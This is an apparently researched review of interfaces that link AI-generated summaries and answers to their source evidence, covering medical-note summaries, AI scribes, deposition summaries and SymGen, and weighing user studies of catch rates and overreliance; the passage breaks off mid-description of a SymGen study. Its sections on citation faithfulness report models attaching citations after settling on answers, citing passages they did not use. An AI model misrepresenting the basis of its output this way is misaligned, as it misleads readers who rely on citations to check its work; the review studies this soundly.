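# Interfaces that link AI-generated text to its evidence, and whether they help people validate it

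## Links between generated text and its sources, and how to tell whether they help

An interface that links AI-generated text to its evidence shows the reader which part of a source each piece of the text is based on. The most familiar links are the numbered citations in AI search answers. Finer links connect phrases, so when the reader points at a few words in a summary, the interface highlights the matching words in the original document. Developers have built such links for summaries of medical records, data extracted from scientific papers, program code and the logs of AI agents.

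Interfaces link generated text to its sources because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write faster than people can check. In *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024), physicians checked and corrected AI summaries of medical notes. A typical summary was 150 words and a typical note 300, and each pair took 10 to 25 minutes. A reader who can jump from a claim to its evidence should need less time, but might also take the link as a sign that someone has already checked the claim, and never follow it.

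### One generated sentence and its source

*Traceable Text* includes an example from the record of a physical examination. The doctor wrote that the patient was in "no apparent distress", with a supple neck and clear lungs, and described the heart in shorthand as "SEM at apex radiating to axilla". SEM is a systolic ejection murmur, an extra sound as the heart pumps. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, rewrote the note for a lay reader. Its version describes the patient as showing "no signs of distress" and everything as "mostly normal apart from an abnormal heart sound".

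To check that sentence, a reader can split it into claims and look for each one in the note:

| Claim in the summary | Passage in the note |
|---|---|
| No signs of distress | "no apparent distress" |
| Mostly normal | the findings on neck, lungs, abdomen and limbs |
| An abnormal heart sound | "SEM at apex radiating to axilla" |

Each entry on the left is an *output segment*, the piece of generated text that a link starts from. Each entry on the right is a *source element*, the piece of the source it points to. A *trace link* is the connection the interface displays between them. *Validation* is the reader's decision about whether the output is right, judged against its sources or against what the user wanted. The link helps the reader find the evidence faster, but the reader still has to compare the output segment with the source element.

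*Granularity* is the size of the linked pieces, and most research has kept them large. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence. The cited unit was a whole document in 43% of them, a paragraph in 40%, a sentence in 12% and a single token (a word or word fragment that a model processes) in 2%. When a link points to a whole document, the reader still has to find the relevant passage.

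Small pieces bring troubles of their own. In the published example the highlight for the heart sound begins one word too early, with "rubs", which belongs to the list of sounds the doctor did *not* hear. A physician reads past that; a patient may not. The middle row of the table is more awkward still, because its evidence lies in four places. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, treat this as an open problem: it is rarely obvious what counts as one statement, and the support for it often lies scattered over several excerpts that may pull in different directions. (They also want labels for kinds of support, such as quotation or deduction.)

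The note also records a blood pressure of 148/74, which many doctors would call raised. A link from "mostly normal" to the neck, lungs and abdomen doesn't point the reader to it. Trace links start from text the model wrote, so anything it left out has no link. Kambhamettu and colleagues partly address this by letting the reader hold down a key to highlight every linked passage in the note, which leaves the omitted passages unhighlighted.

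### References written by the model, and links added afterwards

The most direct way to link generated text to its sources is to have the model write the citations as it writes the text. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model produces text from left to right and chooses each citation based on what it has written so far and the evidence it has been given. That evidence often comes from *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software first searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. The references can be more specific than document numbers. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues) tasks models with producing a structured, sentence-level record of provenance along with the answer.

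*After-the-fact alignment* adds the links after the text has been generated. *Traceable Text*, for example, uses one prompt to have GPT-4 write a summary, a second to split the summary into the smallest possible claims, and a third to match each claim to a passage in the source note. Kambhamettu and colleagues point out that such links need not reflect how the model produced the summary.

Another version uses arithmetic instead of prompts. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026), a program converted each sentence of the summary and the originating note into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places sentences of similar meaning close together. For each summary sentence, it computed the cosine similarity to every sentence of the note (a score that reaches 1 when two embeddings point in the same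 direction) and linked the summary sentence to the best match. It labeled the summary sentence "verified" if that match scored 0.70 or higher.

That word is too strong. The threshold came from clinicians' review of sample matches, without formal statistical validation. Similarity is a poor test of truth, since "5 mg daily" and "50 mg daily" can score as very similar. The rule of one link per sentence would also fail on the "mostly normal" claim above.

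Saxena and colleagues compared citing sources while writing with adding citations afterwards. They used four datasets of questions and claims, and mainly one small open model with 8 billion parameters. Adding citations afterwards usually found more of the expected sources. On ALCE, a benchmark of questions that call for cited answers, the most elaborate after-the-fact method covered 75% of the expected citations, against 37% for its counterpart that cited while writing. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify, citing while writing scored 94% on a combined measure of citation precision and recall but covered only 27% of the expected citations. The after-the-fact method scored 75% on the combined measure and covered 74%. The figures may change with current models, which are far stronger than the one tested, but the trade-off may well remain.

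### Removing parts of the source: ContextCite

Neither approach tests whether the linked passage affected the output. One way to test this is to remove the passage and see what changes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a three-step method based on this idea.

1. The program splits the source text into sentences and deletes a random selection of them, each with probability one half. It then computes how probable the model's original answer would be given only the remaining sentences. The answer's wording stays fixed throughout. The program repeats this for, say, 32 random deletions.

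2. It fits a simple formula that predicts this probability from the list of sentences that were present:

   log(f / (1 − f)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here f is the probability of the original answer, d is the number of sentences, and vᵢ is 1 if the program kept sentence i and 0 if it deleted it. The logarithm on the left maps probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, onto the whole number line, so that a sum can match them. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most of the weights w to zero.

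3. It reads off the weights. A large wᵢ means that the answer becomes much less probable without sentence i, and that sentence becomes the link.

To trace a single phrase, the program uses the probability of that phrase given the answer so far. Deleting the line about the murmur from the patient's note should make "an abnormal heart sound" far less probable, while deleting the line about the neck should hardly change that probability.

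Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a 98-sentence article about Antarctica. Two sentences drove the answer, and 32 deletions were enough to find them. Few deletions are needed because most statements depend on a handful of sentences. If k sentences out of d matter, the number of deletions needed grows roughly as k × log d. The 32 deletions require about 32 times the computation of the original answer, though they can be run in parallel and the results reused for every phrase in the answer.

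To test ContextCite, the researchers removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the original statement fell. Across three datasets and two models, ContextCite matched or beat every rival method, including one that scored sentences by the similarity of their embeddings. The researchers also gave the top-scoring sentences back to a model and had it judge whether its own answer was correct. It judged more accurately with those sentences than with the whole text. No human readers took part, so the experiments don't show whether these links help people.

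The method has known limitations. If several sentences carry the same fact, deleting one changes nothing, and the additive formula fails. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so ContextCite may find no source for it even though the article gives the birth year. Deleting a sentence can also change what a later "he" refers to. If the model learned a fact in training, removing the passage that states it may have no effect.

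Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this last weakness in ContextCite and three later methods. To know which passages a model had already learned, they trained models further on cybersecurity documents, then compared the passage rankings from before and after the training. Agreement was low, between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Part of the disagreement is a matter of definition, since a passage that the model no longer needs does have less influence. But a low score can mean either "irrelevant" or "already known", and the scores could not separate the two. When Trinh and colleagues used them to sort learned passages from new ones, the best result was 52%, against 50% for guessing.

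Reading the model's internal states looks more promising for telling whether an answer came from the supplied text or from memory. The classifiers in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) make this distinction with scores of up to 0.96 out of 1. They do not identify which passage an answer came from, so they cannot link the answer to its source passage.

Other work has put the removal test to new uses. *SelfCite* (2025) uses it to train models that write their own citations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) traces answers to the "thoughts" that some models write before they respond. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls it takes to estimate, with guaranteed accuracy, the effect of removing each source.

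### Why a supporting link need not be a causal link

A *supporting link* leads to a source element that backs the output segment, whether or not the model used it. A *causal link* leads to a source element that influenced what the model wrote. A link can be both, and good citations usually appear to be both.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use a question about the capital of Germany to distinguish a source that supports an answer from one that caused it. A model can answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that names Berlin as the capital. That document supports the answer but did not cause it. If the model instead cites a document about Berlin's night-life because the word "Berlin" occurs there, the document neither supports nor caused the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a source can also cause a claim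 without supporting it, as when a model misreads a sentence and writes something false. A link to the misread sentence would help someone checking for errors find the mistake.

To check a single statement against its source, a reader only needs to know whether the source supports it. A reader who finds the murmur in the note can accept "an abnormal heart sound" regardless of how GPT-4 produced the phrase. Wallat and colleagues want more than support in law and medicine, where documents are complex and a reader may be unable to judge support at a glance. That reader relies on the belief that the model worked from the cited text, which is false if the citation was chosen after the answer was written.

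Wallat and colleagues tested how often Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give cited answers, picks its citations after settling on an answer. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another passage that the model had not cited for it. Then they asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 55% when the model had earlier cited it for something else. Their abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", which overstates the result because the test measured how often the model cited passages containing planted words, which ordinary sources don't have.

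*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a comparison without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, even though the Ledger article was still in its input. When the words were added to relevant passages that the model had not cited, this happened with 9% to 15% of the cited statements on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and with 2.9% on a set built from web text.

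The comparison also showed that raw citation counts can mislead. For passages that the model had already cited for another statement, the raw citation rates ranged from 79% to 90%, but the model cited all of those passages even without the planted words. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the statement in question, the rates fell to between 11% and 20%. Wallat and colleagues ran no such comparison, so their 55% is hard to interpret.

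Khan and Bhuyan concede that even the lower figures could have an innocent explanation. The doctored passage does contain the words, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The experiments show that a few shared words can redirect a citation, but it is still unknown how often an ordinary citation points to a passage that did not contribute to the answer. Training for correct answers does not seem to help, since three search agents built from the same small model moved their citations about as often as that model did, and one of them slightly more often.

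### Measuring whether links help

Studies of linked text measure several outcomes, and a link can improve one while worsening another. *Time* is how long a person takes to reach a decision. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that users reject. A *false rejection* is a correct output that a user rejects. *Stated trust* is what people report on a questionnaire, while *reliance* is whether they actually accept, use or change the output. *Overreliance* is accepting wrong output because an AI system produced or endorsed it.

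What people say about their trust in a text is a poor substitute for measuring how they use it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 researchers edit AI-written scholarly text and measured reliance by how many characters they changed. Participants reported less trust when they had detailed links between claims and evidence than when they had ordinary source citations, but their reliance did not change. Counting edits is also an imperfect measure, because it doesn't distinguish people who rightly leave correct text alone from those who overrely on the AI and leave errors in place. Usability ratings are even weaker evidence that an interface helps people validate text. Parambath and colleagues asked clinicians how they liked an interface but did not test whether they caught mistakes with it.

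When a study does record accepted and rejected outputs, the results combine as follows:

**Overall accuracy = p × (accuracy on correct outputs) + (1 − p) × (catch rate)**

Here p is the share of outputs that are correct, and accuracy on correct outputs is 1 minus the false rejection rate. Researchers often set p to one half, because a test with few errors gives them few chances to see whether people catch errors. In daily use p may be far higher, and an interface that appeared to help in the study can then appear to hurt, or vice versa.

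Suppose that links help readers catch 20 percentage points more of the wrong outputs, but also make them more suspicious, so they reject 10 points more of the correct ones. Overall accuracy rises by 5 points on a test set where half the outputs are correct, but falls by 8.5 points where 95% are correct. If p is the share of outputs that are correct, accuracy improves only when the increase in the catch rate is more than p / (1 − p) times the increase in the false rejection rate. That factor is 1 on a balanced set and 19 when 95% of outputs are correct.

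Average accuracy can also hide the harm that critics of such links worry about. If links only make every output look more trustworthy, readers might accept 10 percentage points more of the correct outputs and catch 10 points fewer of the wrong ones. In a test where half the outputs are wrong, overall accuracy would not change. If 95% of outputs were correct, it would rise by 9 points even though readers missed more errors. People may also check more carefully in a test where half the outputs are wrong than in a job where errors are rare.

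The formula also weights a missed error the same as a needless rejection, which is seldom right for a medical record. A study is therefore most useful when it reports the two rates separately, along with the p of its test set. Kambhamettu and colleagues came close to this by putting summaries with real errors and summaries that experts had verified in separate phases.

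## AI summaries linked to medical records and conversation transcripts

The strongest sign so far that links can help people catch errors comes from patients reading medical notes. Doctors write these notes mainly for other doctors, but some countries require that patients can read them too. A patient who doesn't know what "SEM at apex" means can read a plain-language summary, but will struggle to check it against the note, which uses the jargon that the summary replaced. Kambhamettu and colleagues designed Traceable Text for these readers.

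### How a wrong claim looks in Traceable Text

Three prompts produce the summary, the claims and the links. The first instructs GPT-4 to avoid jargon and include only what a non-expert would want to know. The second includes sample summaries in which the claims cover nearly every word, because only words within a claim can be linked.

The interface shows the summary and the note side by side, with the summary's claims in light blue. When the reader points at a claim, the claim and its passage in the note both turn a deeper blue. Pointing at a passage also highlights the claim that summarizes it. Four participants in the study liked having technical terms linked to plain words. Passages stay unmarked until the reader points at them or their claims, so the page doesn't fill up with color.

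If the model invented a claim outright, the third prompt may find no passage for it, leaving the claim without a highlight. More often, the note contains something on the same topic, and the claim links to that. In one example, the summary tells a patient that her doctor requested additional tests to monitor her blood pressure, but the link leads to a line that describes her hypertension as stable. The doctor had requested new values only for cholesterol. With both lines highlighted, the reader has a fair chance of noticing that nobody ordered a blood pressure test.

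A missing highlight is a weaker warning because it can mean that the claim has no basis, that the second prompt skipped those words, or that the third prompt failed to find the supporting passage.

Physicians who specialize in clinical informatics checked 159 links from 10 notes. They judged 129 fully correct and 12 wrong, and found "semantic issues" in the other 18, where the claim and the passage differed slightly in meaning. One summary had "sore throat and cough" where the doctor had written "rhinopharyngitis", an inflammation of the nose and throat that often, but not always, causes both symptoms.

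The twelve wrong links, a little more than one per summary, are less serious than they sound. Most were wrong because the summary itself was wrong, so no passage could have supported the claim. Such a link may be the most useful one on the page, as with the blood pressure tests. The physicians also counted a link as wrong when it led to only one of two relevant sentences. That is more likely to mislead, since the highlighted sentence is relevant and the reader has no indication that there is another.

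### The study with patients

Kambhamettu and colleagues recruited 21 people, 16 of them from a patient and family advisory council, and analyzed the answers of the 20 who finished. Half of those who gave their age were 60 or older. Each person first answered four questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors, two with links and two without. They then answered four more about notes with expert-verified summaries, again half with links. Every question had five options, any number of which could be right, and an answer counted only if the whole selection was correct, so guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

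| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with errors | 28 of 40 (70%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Average time, summaries with errors | 1.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Correct answers, verified summaries | 36 of 40 (90%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

When the summaries contained errors, people answered far more accurately with links than without them. Without links, they got seven questions in eight wrong even though they also had the note, apparently because they were answering from the summary. Their confidence in those answers did not differ significantly from their confidence when they had links, which suggests that they didn't notice the errors.

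The statistics overstate how certain the result is. The reported χ² of 27.3 matches a test that treats the 80 answers as coming from 80 unrelated people, but 20 people gave four answers each. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so they carry less information than the test assumes. This flaw isn't enough to dismiss the result, though. The group got 23 more answers right with links, and nobody could gain more than two, so at least 12 of the 20 people did better with links than without. A bigger worry is that this part of the study tested only four errors, in four notes, and four other errors might have produced quite different percentages.

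The questions also helped participants find the errors. Kambhamettu and colleagues wrote tricky questions that could be answered correctly only by noticing that the summary and the note disagreed. Someone asked about blood pressure tests will point at the claim about blood pressure tests, and the link will lead them to the relevant part of the note. A patient reading at home has no such question as a guide and has to decide which of about 16 linked claims, if any, to check. The 70% is therefore best read as the catch rate among people whose attention is already on the incorrect claim, and the rate in ordinary reading is probably lower.

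The last part of the study was closer to ordinary reading. Participants spent five to ten minutes with one of their own medical notes, which the researchers had put through the same software. Six people started from the summary and used the links to look up details, and three of those followed every link. Five started from the note and used the links to make sense of it. Only two used links in both directions, mainly to check whether the summary was true. One person found an error, but it was in the doctor's note, not the summary. Nearly everyone said they would use the interface again, though they seem to have valued it mostly as a reading aid rather than as a way to validate the summary.

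The study also doesn't show whether links make people reject correct text. The researchers told participants that experts had validated every summary in the second set, so participants had no reason to doubt those summaries. The rise from 75% to 90% on that set could be due to chance (p = 0.08). To measure false rejections, a study would have to mix correct and incorrect summaries without telling readers which were which.

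GPT-4 is also several generations old. When medical residents reviewed 34 of its summaries, they reported fabrications in only three and *extrapolations* (claims that go beyond the note without contradicting it) in three. Current models probably make fewer such errors, so readers who follow the links will almost always find that the summary matches the note, and may stop following them.

### Click-to-inspect, and why similarity is not support

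Parambath and colleagues built their click-to-inspect interface for clinicians who meet a new patient with years of records. Clicking any sentence in the AI summary opens the note it came from, scrolls to the best-matching sentence and highlights it. The summary has no citation marks, and clinicians said they liked being able to read without interruption.

A summary sentence whose best match scores below 0.70 in cosine similarity counts as "unverified", though a click on it still works. A negated sentence shows what is wrong with calling the others "verified". Suppose a note contains "The patient denies chest pain" and the summary has "The patient reports chest pain". Each sentence has five words, and they share four. If a program represents each sentence by its word counts, the cosine similarity is the number of shared words divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths:

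4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.80

That clears the threshold, although the two sentences mean opposite things. Click-to-inspect uses learned embeddings instead of word counts, so its score for this pair would be different. But such models learn to place sentences about the same thing close together, and both sentences are about the same patient's chest pain. A high score is good evidence that a passage is on the right topic, but the passage may still contradict the summary.

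The link would still be useful here. A clinician who clicks on "reports chest pain" lands on "denies chest pain" and sees the mistake at once, just as Traceable Text led the reader to the line on hypertension. The word "verified" is harmful because it gives a clinician a reason not to click. An interface that only found the closest passage and let the reader judge it would be safer than one that also used the same score to label the claim "verified".

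Parambath and colleagues tested the interface with 46 clinicians, from medical students to attending physicians, in half-hour video sessions. The participants thought aloud as they read summaries of two invented patient charts. They then filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire, and gave the interface an average of 86.25 out of 100. This high score fits with their comments, as many were tired of citations that lead to a long note and leave them to scroll through it.

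The study had no comparison condition, so it can't show that clinicians did better, or even felt better, than with ordinary citations. Participants said that clicking saved time, but the researchers didn't time them. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure error detection. One clinician said that seeing the exact line "makes it much easier to trust the summary", which could reflect overreliance as easily as careful checking. All three authors hold equity in Abstractive Health, the company that developed the interface.

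Participants also said a single highlighted sentence was enough for checking, which the authors take as support for showing only one. This is weak support, because a clinician who sees one matching sentence can't tell whether another sentence later in the same note qualifies it.

### Summaries of sworn testimony

Conversations are awkward sources because a fact may be split between a question and its answer, and people contradict and correct themselves. Lawyers face this problem with depositions, in which a witness testifies under oath before a trial. The transcripts often run to hundreds of pages, and a lawyer who relies on an AI summary has to check it against the transcript.

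Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, present a prototype that starts from the transcript instead of the summary. A language model first extracts the key facts from the testimony and writes each as a self-contained sentence, with the page and line numbers where the witness said it. A model then compares this list with the summary and grades each fact as fully present, partly present or missing.

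This gives the lawyer a list of what the summary left out, which links from the summary can't show. Each missing fact has its own citation, so the lawyer can click through to the testimony and decide whether the fact matters. However, any fact the model overlooked when extracting facts from the transcript will be absent from both the summary and the list.

The prototype shows two summaries of the same deposition side by side so that a lawyer can choose between them. Facts in both summaries are green, facts only in the first are blue, and facts only in the second are yellow. Pointing at a fact in one summary highlights its counterpart in the other, so the lawyer doesn't have to search for it when the summaries order and word their facts differently.

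The prototype also gives each citation in a summary three labels, which rate whether it is accurate, whether it covers the claim and whether it is sufficient. In the published example, a summary puts the value of a life insurance policy at $10 million. The deposition supports the amount but does not specify life insurance. The prototype correctly marks the citation as insufficient, but also marks it as "accurate" and "covered". A hurried lawyer could conclude that the citation has only a minor problem, when the testimony doesn't establish what the $10 million was for. Three labels give more information than click-to-inspect's single score, but two of them are misleading in this example.

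Farzi and colleagues describe a design but report no test with lawyers. They used two dated models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the summaries and Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller and weaker model, to evaluate them. One author works at Nextpoint, a legal software company that supported the work with a gift.

Farzi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Norkute and colleagues (2021), in which highlighting the source text raised legal experts' trust in AI summaries and shortened their editing time. They count this as a success for highlighting. It might be, but less editing can also mean that the experts missed more errors.

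### Clinical notes linked to the recorded visit

AI scribes record a visit to the doctor, transcribe it and draft a clinical note for the clinician to sign. Abridge sells a scribe with a feature called Linked Evidence. According to Abridge's help page *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*, the clinician can select any text in the draft, and the software highlights the corresponding passage in the transcript. Double-clicking the passage plays the original audio. Because clinicians choose the text, they can check a single drug dose or a whole paragraph.

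Abridge tells users that they can see "exactly which part of the transcript" the draft text "came from", which is a claim about what caused the software to write that text. The help page doesn't explain how the software finds the passage, so a clinician can't tell whether the software based the text on that passage or the passage is only the closest match.

The audio matters because the transcript is also machine-generated. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of Epic's AI scribe in a cardiology clinic, reports that the software turned *pantoprazole*, a drug for stomach acid, into "plantenzorg" (Dutch for plant care). It also turned *nebivolol*, a blood pressure drug, into a statement that the patient was having no fun. Those errors are obvious, but a plausible wrong drug name or dose is more dangerous, and a link to the transcript would show the clinician the same error. The clinician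 could catch it only by checking the recording, if the clinic has kept it.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how often notes from three unnamed commercial AI scribes contained errors, using 142 consultations. Most of the consultations were recordings with actors or existing research material, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. Language models searched the resulting 565 notes for errors, and models from different companies then tried to refute each candidate error in two further reviews. By this count, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. Two clinicians checked samples of the errors that were not refuted and upheld 32 of 33.

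The share of notes with an error depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues varied the standard on a sample of the notes, it ranged from 28% to 97%. The scribes also had no access to the patient's record, which would have supplied some of the names and dates they invented. Excluding invented names and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. All these figures describe drafts that no clinician had corrected. Even at the lowest rate, a clinician who signs 20 notes a day would see several with an error.

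Clinicians could still miss some of these errors after checking the linked evidence. Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. A link from that section would presumably lead to the part of the call where someone talks about the rash, and the wording would match. The clinician would have to notice that the note presents something said over the phone as a doctor's observation.

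Fox and colleagues also found notes that recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly taken it back. This happened in a single consultation, with two of the products, so it may be rare. But any link to a conversation can have this problem, because the linked passage may support the note even though the speaker retracts the statement later. Someone who reads only the highlighted lines will miss the retraction. The same can happen with depositions when a witness corrects an earlier answer.

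Omissions are the largest gap in what these links help clinicians check. Links from the draft note to the conversation won't reveal an allergy that the patient mentioned and the scribe left out. In the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compare with their own, human reviewers classed between 54% and 86% of all errors as omissions. In their own audit, the share was 23.1%, and they think different reviewing standards could explain the spread. To catch omissions, the clinician would need links from the conversation to the note, or a list of missing facts like the one Farzi and colleagues produce for depositions.

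Official documents on AI scribes nevertheless converge on clinician verification as the main safeguard, according to the review *Regulating the drafting fiction*. One of the documents requires the clinician to confirm that the captured information is "true, accurate, and complete". Linked Evidence can help the clinician check that the information is true and accurate, but to check that it is complete, the clinician has to rely on memory of the visit or go through the whole transcript.

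### Whether clinicians open the links

No published study appears to have measured how often clinicians open the links from an AI scribe's note to the recorded visit, or how many errors they catch when they do. The existing figures measure how well software catches errors. HLTH (2025) reported that Abridge tested its automatic checker on more than 10,000 encounters and found that it caught 97% of confabulations (made-up statements), compared with 82% for GPT-4o. Abridge still calls clinician oversight critical and presents Linked Evidence as part of it, but the report gives no catch rate for clinicians.

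Researchers have studied Abridge several times. Albrecht, Shanks and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing clinical documentation with ambient artificial intelligence*, surveyed clinicians at the University of Kansas Medical Center before and after they began using it. Of the 99 who answered the second survey, 81% agreed it made their documentation easy and 67% agreed it reduced their risk of burnout. Albrecht and colleagues, one of whom works at Abridge, suggest that being able to see and hear the evidence at once may have contributed to these results, but they report no data on whether anyone used that feature.

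Other studies measure note quality and time. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of Abridge with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. Abridge's notes were similar in quality for adults and worse for children. Physicians typed more of the note themselves with Abridge than with human scribes, and spent longer in the notes section of the record. They may have been checking and correcting the draft, or filling in what it lacked. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomized trial with 238 physicians, tested two other AI scribes, and its main outcome was time spent writing notes.

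Comparing AI drafts with the notes clinicians finally sign would show which errors they removed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that few researchers have done this with real visits. Researchers would also need to log clicks on the links to show whether the links contributed to those corrections.

In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients they had only the record, and for others they also had an AI summary that listed references to the source notes at the bottom. When they had the summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. Their overall accuracy was 86.7% with access to the summary and 88.1% without it, and they took 9.5 minutes per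 patient with it and 10.3 without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

So these physicians skipped the record for most questions and did about as well as they had without a summary. That was reasonable if the summaries were mostly right. The experiment was not designed to test the effect of wrong summaries, and it compared having a summary with having none, so it provides little evidence about the references themselves. Physicians valued the references, but some disliked scrolling to the end of the summary to use them and asked for links that respond to hovering. Verma and colleagues also found that physicians who used the summary more finished faster. If they were faster because they didn't open the record, the goals of making checks easier and saving time may conflict.

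*Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views* (Emén, Torsvik and colleagues, 2026) reports a rarer kind of evidence, a log of what physicians clicked. Twenty-nine physicians each reviewed three complex cases with 997 to 3,050 pages of notes, using a tool that offered summaries with links to the notes behind them. Reviews took 24 minutes on average, and physicians opened an average of 2.9 links per review. They also opened 8.3 clinical notes per review, which suggests they were willing to read the originals.

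These summaries were written mainly by a physician, so readers had less reason to doubt them than if a language model had written them. But the readers were also in a quiet test session with no patients waiting, so clinicians on a busy ward would probably not open many more links.

NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, introduced links as a remedy for errors that clinicians had missed in AI summaries. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested AI drafts of the section of a discharge summary that recounts the patient's stay, using 100 admissions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, residents edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of summaries that physicians had written. Senior physicians then reviewed the results and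 found more inaccuracies left in the summaries that had started as AI drafts. They also rated those summaries as more complete, so the residents may have had good reasons to change less.

NYU Langone responded by linking every fact in the AI summaries to the note it came from. It is unknown whether residents now catch more errors. The hospital system plans a randomized trial in which it will give the tool to only some clinicians, then compare the quality of the two groups' notes and the time they spend on them. Because the tool includes both drafts and links, the trial will measure their combined effect. Measuring the separate effect of the links would require a third group that gets the drafts without them.

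## Answers in which the model marks its own references

The most direct way to measure the effect of links is to show people the same text with and without them. Researchers have done this for two systems in which the model marks its own references as it writes. In both studies, the marks made people about 20 to 25% faster. People caught about as many errors with the marks as without them in one study, but missed many more wrong answers with the marks in the other.

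### SymGen: placeholders that software fills in

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the earlier system, SymGen. SymGen needs structured source data, such as a table of basketball statistics. Where a value from the table belongs in a sentence, the model writes a placeholder with the field's name, and ordinary software then replaces the placeholder with the value. When the reader points at the value, the interface shows the field's name and highlights the field in the table.

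One of the published sample outputs is GPT-4's biography of a fictional philosopher, Helmut Kaiser. Here are four fragments with slightly shortened placeholders, next to the text that results when software fills them in from Kaiser's record:

| What the model wrote | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| born on `{{ birth_date }}` in `{{ birth_place }}` | born on 17 August 1863 in Nuremberg |
| He studied at `{{ name }}` | He studied at Helmut Kaiser |
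| his native language, `{{ language }}` | his native language, Germany |
| passed away on `{{ death_date }}` in `{{ resting_place }}` | passed away on October 17, 1947 in Frankfurt am Main, Germany |

Only the first fragment works as intended. In the second, the model used the wrong field, so the text gives Kaiser himself as the place where he studied. In the third, it used the right field, but the record lists his language as "Germany" and the software copied the mistake. In the fourth, the model used the field for Kaiser's burial place instead of his place of death, and the result is true only because he died in the city where he was buried.

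In MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses*, an article from the researchers' department, Shen says the copied text can't contain errors because the software copies each value word for word. That is true in a narrow sense, because the model can't mistype or invent a value it never writes. The copying also makes SymGen's links causal by design, since the value on the screen comes from the linked field. But the model may still pick the wrong field for the sentence.

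Readers can tell without a link that "He studied at Helmut Kaiser" is wrong. The same mistake is much harder to spot in a basketball report, where most of the fields hold small numbers. In a practice question from the user study, the text says Stephen Curry scored 38 points when he scored 37. Pointing at the 38 shows that it is his team's three-point shooting percentage. A reader who looks at the label will catch the error, but one who only sees that the number has a link may assume it has been checked. The burial place could lead a careful reader to the opposite mistake, rejecting a true sentence because its label is wrong.

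Three of the SymGen researchers checked the references in 20 basketball summaries and judged more than 99.5% correct for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers also tried adding links afterwards by searching the finished text for each value in the table, but only 35% to 46% of those links were correct. Each game has an average of 644 fields, so the same number appears in many places. A language model would probably match values to fields better than a text search does, so the comparison somewhat overstates SymGen's advantage, but it still shows why it helps to record the field while writing.

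The words around the values are not protected in this way. One sample game ended with Atlanta beating Orlando 95–88. If the model wrote that Atlanta *lost* 95–88, both scores would still link to the right fields. Shen suggests that unhighlighted text shows readers where to look harder, which is sensible but helps only if they do so.

Placeholders can also contain arithmetic, such as adding the scores of two quarters to get the half-time score. In one failure, the model added 1 to a value for no good reason, and the "+1" was visible in the formula. Unlike these formulas, citations rarely show how the model got from the source to the claim.

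Writing with placeholders made some answers worse. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 answered 94% acceptably in plain text but 66% with placeholders. GPT-4's rate fell by only a few points, and current models' rates would presumably fall less.

### Faster checking with SymGen, but no more errors caught

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 people online to compare summaries of basketball games with the official statistics. Each person judged four summaries, two with links and two without, and was paid extra for correct judgments. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error. The researchers created errors by swapping one placeholder for another whose value was at most 2 higher or lower.

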